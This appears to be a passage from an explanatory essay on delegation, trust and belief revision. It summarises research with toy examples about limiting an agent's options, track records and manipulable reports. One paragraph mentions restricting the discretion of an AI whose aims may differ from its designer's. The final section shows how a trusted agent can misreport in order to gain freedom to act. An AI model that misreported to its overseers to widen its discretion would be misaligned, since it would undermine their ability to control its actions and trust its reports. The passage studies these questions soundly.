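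*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) shows that letting a biased agent decide can become worse for you when the agent gets better information. This can happen when the available evidence favours the action the agent likes less. Making the agent's preferences more similar to yours, however, never makes letting it decide worse.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a part in Ana's car will fail. Replacing it costs her $100 and a failure costs $200, so she wants a new part only if the chance is above 50 percent. Her mechanic enjoys the work and would replace the part if the chance were above 35 percent.

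| Mechanic's information | What he does | Ana's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No test | leaves the part | $60 |
| Weak test, which gives a 20 or 40 percent chance of failure | replaces it at 40 percent | $70 |
| Perfect test | replaces it only if it would fail | $30 |

The weak test gives the mechanic just enough evidence to justify the repair by his standards but not by Ana's. If she knows he is biased but not by how much, she can't tell whether a slightly better test would help her.

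### Limiting the other agent's options

Alice could make Betty safe by taking away one option. Economists have studied this approach since Bengt Holmström's work in 1980. In their models, one person decides how much freedom to allow by choosing a set of permitted decisions, and a better-informed person picks from that set.

In the earlier example of Ben's birthday dinner, Ana wants to cover a cost of up to $100 that only Ben knows, and Ben wants $10 more than the cost. When he could only tell her about the cost, her typical error was $18 at best. If she gives him her bank card instead, he always takes $10 too much, so she does better by letting him choose than by asking him.

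She can do slightly better by setting a limit of $90. This makes no difference if dinner costs $80 or less. If it costs $85, Ben takes $90 instead of $95, and if it costs $100, he is $10 short. Her typical error falls to about $9.30, the lowest possible with any limit. The benefit of letting him choose is clearer when their preferences differ more. If Ben wants $25 extra, talking doesn't help and Ana's typical error stays at $29, but giving him a card with a $75 limit reduces it to about $20.

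In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) characterise the best set of options for a wide variety of preferences. They show that this set is a range with no gaps when the two people's preferences are similar enough.

Ana also has to keep her word. If Ben takes $60, she can work out that his dinner costs $50, and she will want $10 back. If he expects her to ask for it, he will take more to begin with, and she can then trust his choice no more than she could trust what he tells her. *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) studies how a long relationship can make such promises credible. Ana is more likely to respect the limit this year if breaking her promise would spoil every later birthday.

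#### When Ana doesn't know the odds

The $90 limit depends on our assumption that every cost is equally likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that Ana has no idea how likely each cost is, so she tries to minimize her largest possible loss. If she has to fix the permitted amounts in advance, she can do no better than to let Ben take any amount up to $100 if he wants no more than $50 extra, and otherwise give him a flat $50. A $90 limit doesn't improve her worst case, because he still takes $10 too much whenever dinner costs $80 or less.

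Ana can do better by leaving part of the decision to chance. Suppose Ben wants $50 extra. Under the best rule, Ana always lets him take $40.80 and never lets him take anything between that and $59.20. She decides at random whether to also permit a range of higher amounts, and where that range begins and ends. This lowers her worst typical error from $50 to $40.80.

The gap prevents Ben from taking a little extra when he needs very little. If dinner costs nothing, he would like $50, which is $9.20 more than the default of $40.80. He would prefer any permitted amount less than $9.20 from $50 to the default, so Ana has to rule out everything between $40.80 and $59.20. If dinner costs much more, he will be willing to choose an amount above the gap.

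The random rule is hardly worth using when the conflict is small. If Ben wants $10 extra, it reduces Ana's worst typical error by less than a tenth of a cent. But He and colleagues also prove that the rule stays optimal when all Ana knows about Ben's preferences is an upper limit on the extra money he might want.

#### When Ana doesn't know what Ben wants

Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, plan for the worst case over the other agent's preferences. They find that, if the decision is a single number such as an amount of money, it is always best to permit a range with no gaps. He et al. get a gap because they take the agent's bias as known and plan for the worst case over the cost of dinner. So what an observer should permit can depend on which fact she doesn't know.

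Alonso and colleagues also find that not knowing the other agent's preferences can justify giving it more freedom, including options that the observer would never choose herself. Alice's every-completion test would suggest the opposite, because it rules out any option that might be a mistake. But someone deciding which options to permit also has to consider what the other agent would do without each one.

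If the other agent makes many decisions, the observer can limit them as a group. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) studies someone who is unsure of an agent's preferences and wants the best result in the worst case, given what those preferences might be. The best rules can be as simple as a ranking, a budget or a quota. Under these rules, the agent acts as if it shared the preferences of the person who set the rules, whichever of the possible preferences it has.

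For example, suppose a school doesn't know whether a teacher is generous or strict with grades. If it requires the teacher to give exactly five As in a class of 20, both a generous teacher and a strict one will give them to the five best students. The school doesn't need to know how generous the teacher is, but it does need to know that the teacher wants better students to get better grades, because a quota wouldn't stop a teacher from favouring friends' children.

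Hunter speculates that the same approach could show when to trust machines with ethical decisions. If we judge actions by a utilitarian ranking of outcomes, we can trust a machine whose predicted choices are among the best by that ranking. This assumes we can write down the ranking and know both the machine's preferences and what it can distinguish. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) instead study how to limit the discretion of an AI whose aims may differ from its designer's, for example by restricting how many people it can select for a risky treatment.

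### How a track record changes trust

Alice can learn whether to trust Betty by letting her choose a few times. In our example with probabilities, the chance that Betty dislikes mess was 90 percent. If Alice leaves Betty alone with yogurt and Betty makes a mess, this chance falls to 18 percent. The chance of another mess is then 82 percent, so Alice should start supervising her.

If there is no mess, Alice can be certain that Betty dislikes mess, because we assumed that otherwise she would always use her fingers. If instead a Betty who likes mess would use a spoon half the time, one clean snack raises the probability that she dislikes mess from 90 to only about 95 percent. Alice learns nothing about what Betty would do alone from snacks she supervised or from any amount of candy. Good behavior with small things may also be weak evidence about large ones, since Betty might behave well until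 she gets a chance to make a very large mess.

Records of what people have said are useful too. *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* (Hunter and Tadey, 2023) describes software that tracks how strongly one agent trusts another to tell states apart, and adjusts that trust based on how accurate past reports were. The software can also compare how strong that trust is with how strongly the listener holds its own beliefs.

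Degrees of trust help when two sources disagree. Suppose the patient trusts the doctor's ability to recognise diamonds at level 1 and the jeweller's at level 5. The doctor says the jewel is fake, and the jeweller says it is real. Hunter and Booth suggest ignoring the weakest distinctions first, and continuing until the reports no longer conflict. At level 1, the patient stops relying on the doctor to recognise diamonds, so the conflict disappears and the patient believes the jeweller.

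Often nobody can check whether a report was accurate. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) discusses people who judge a source by how well its reports match what they already believe. If someone tells you that the Earth is flat, you may find that claim slightly more likely than before, but you will also think the person is less reliable.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a restaurant has closed, and an 80 percent chance that Ben is reliable, meaning he is always right. If he isn't reliable, he is equally likely to say it has closed or say it hasn't. When he tells her it has closed, the chance that it has rises to 50 percent, and the chance that he is reliable falls to 44 percent. This is reasonable if her first estimate was sound. But if she had no good reason to think the restaurant was open, she has lost trust in the person who could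 have corrected her. She should restore that trust if she later finds the doors locked.

### How a trusted source can mislead you

Trusting someone's expertise gives them some power over what you believe. Booth and Hunter illustrate this with a lamp that takes two batteries. It is bright if both work, dim if only one does, and off if neither does. In our version, Alice supplies one battery, which she believes works, and Betty supplies the other. Betty then tests the lamp in private. Alice trusts her to tell bright, dim and off apart, but not to know which battery has failed when the light is dim.

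| What Betty says | What Alice concludes about Betty's battery |
|---|---|
| "My battery works." | no opinion |
| "My battery is dead." | it is dead |
| "Both batteries work." | it works |

If Betty says only that her own battery works, Alice suspects that Betty saw a dim light and drew the wrong conclusion. If Betty says that both batteries work, Alice infers that Betty saw a bright light and believes her. So even if Betty saw only a dim light, she can convince Alice that her own battery works by claiming that both do.

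Booth and Hunter call a method of revising beliefs *manipulable* if a source can sometimes get someone to believe a claim by saying something else when stating the claim directly would fail. They don't see this as a flaw, because trusting someone means being willing to believe what they say. They also prove that if the direct claim fails, Betty can't succeed with a weaker one, such as "my battery works or yours does". A manipulative statement has to rule out something that the direct claim left open, as "both batteries work" does. This gives Alice some reason to be careful when a source with something to gain is more specific than the question required.

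The problem is more serious when Alice uses Betty's report to decide whether to let her act. Suppose only Betty has looked in the bowl, and Alice trusts her to recognise whether it holds yogurt or candy. If Betty likes mess and the snack is yogurt, she can say it's candy. Alice lets anyone eat candy however they like, so she lets Betty choose, and Betty uses her fingers. A trust partition can't prevent this, because it records what Alice thinks Betty can recognise, not whether Betty will report it honestly. To avoid this, Alice has to look in the bowl herself, have independent evidence of what Betty wants, or give Betty a spoon and rule out fingers whatever the snack is.
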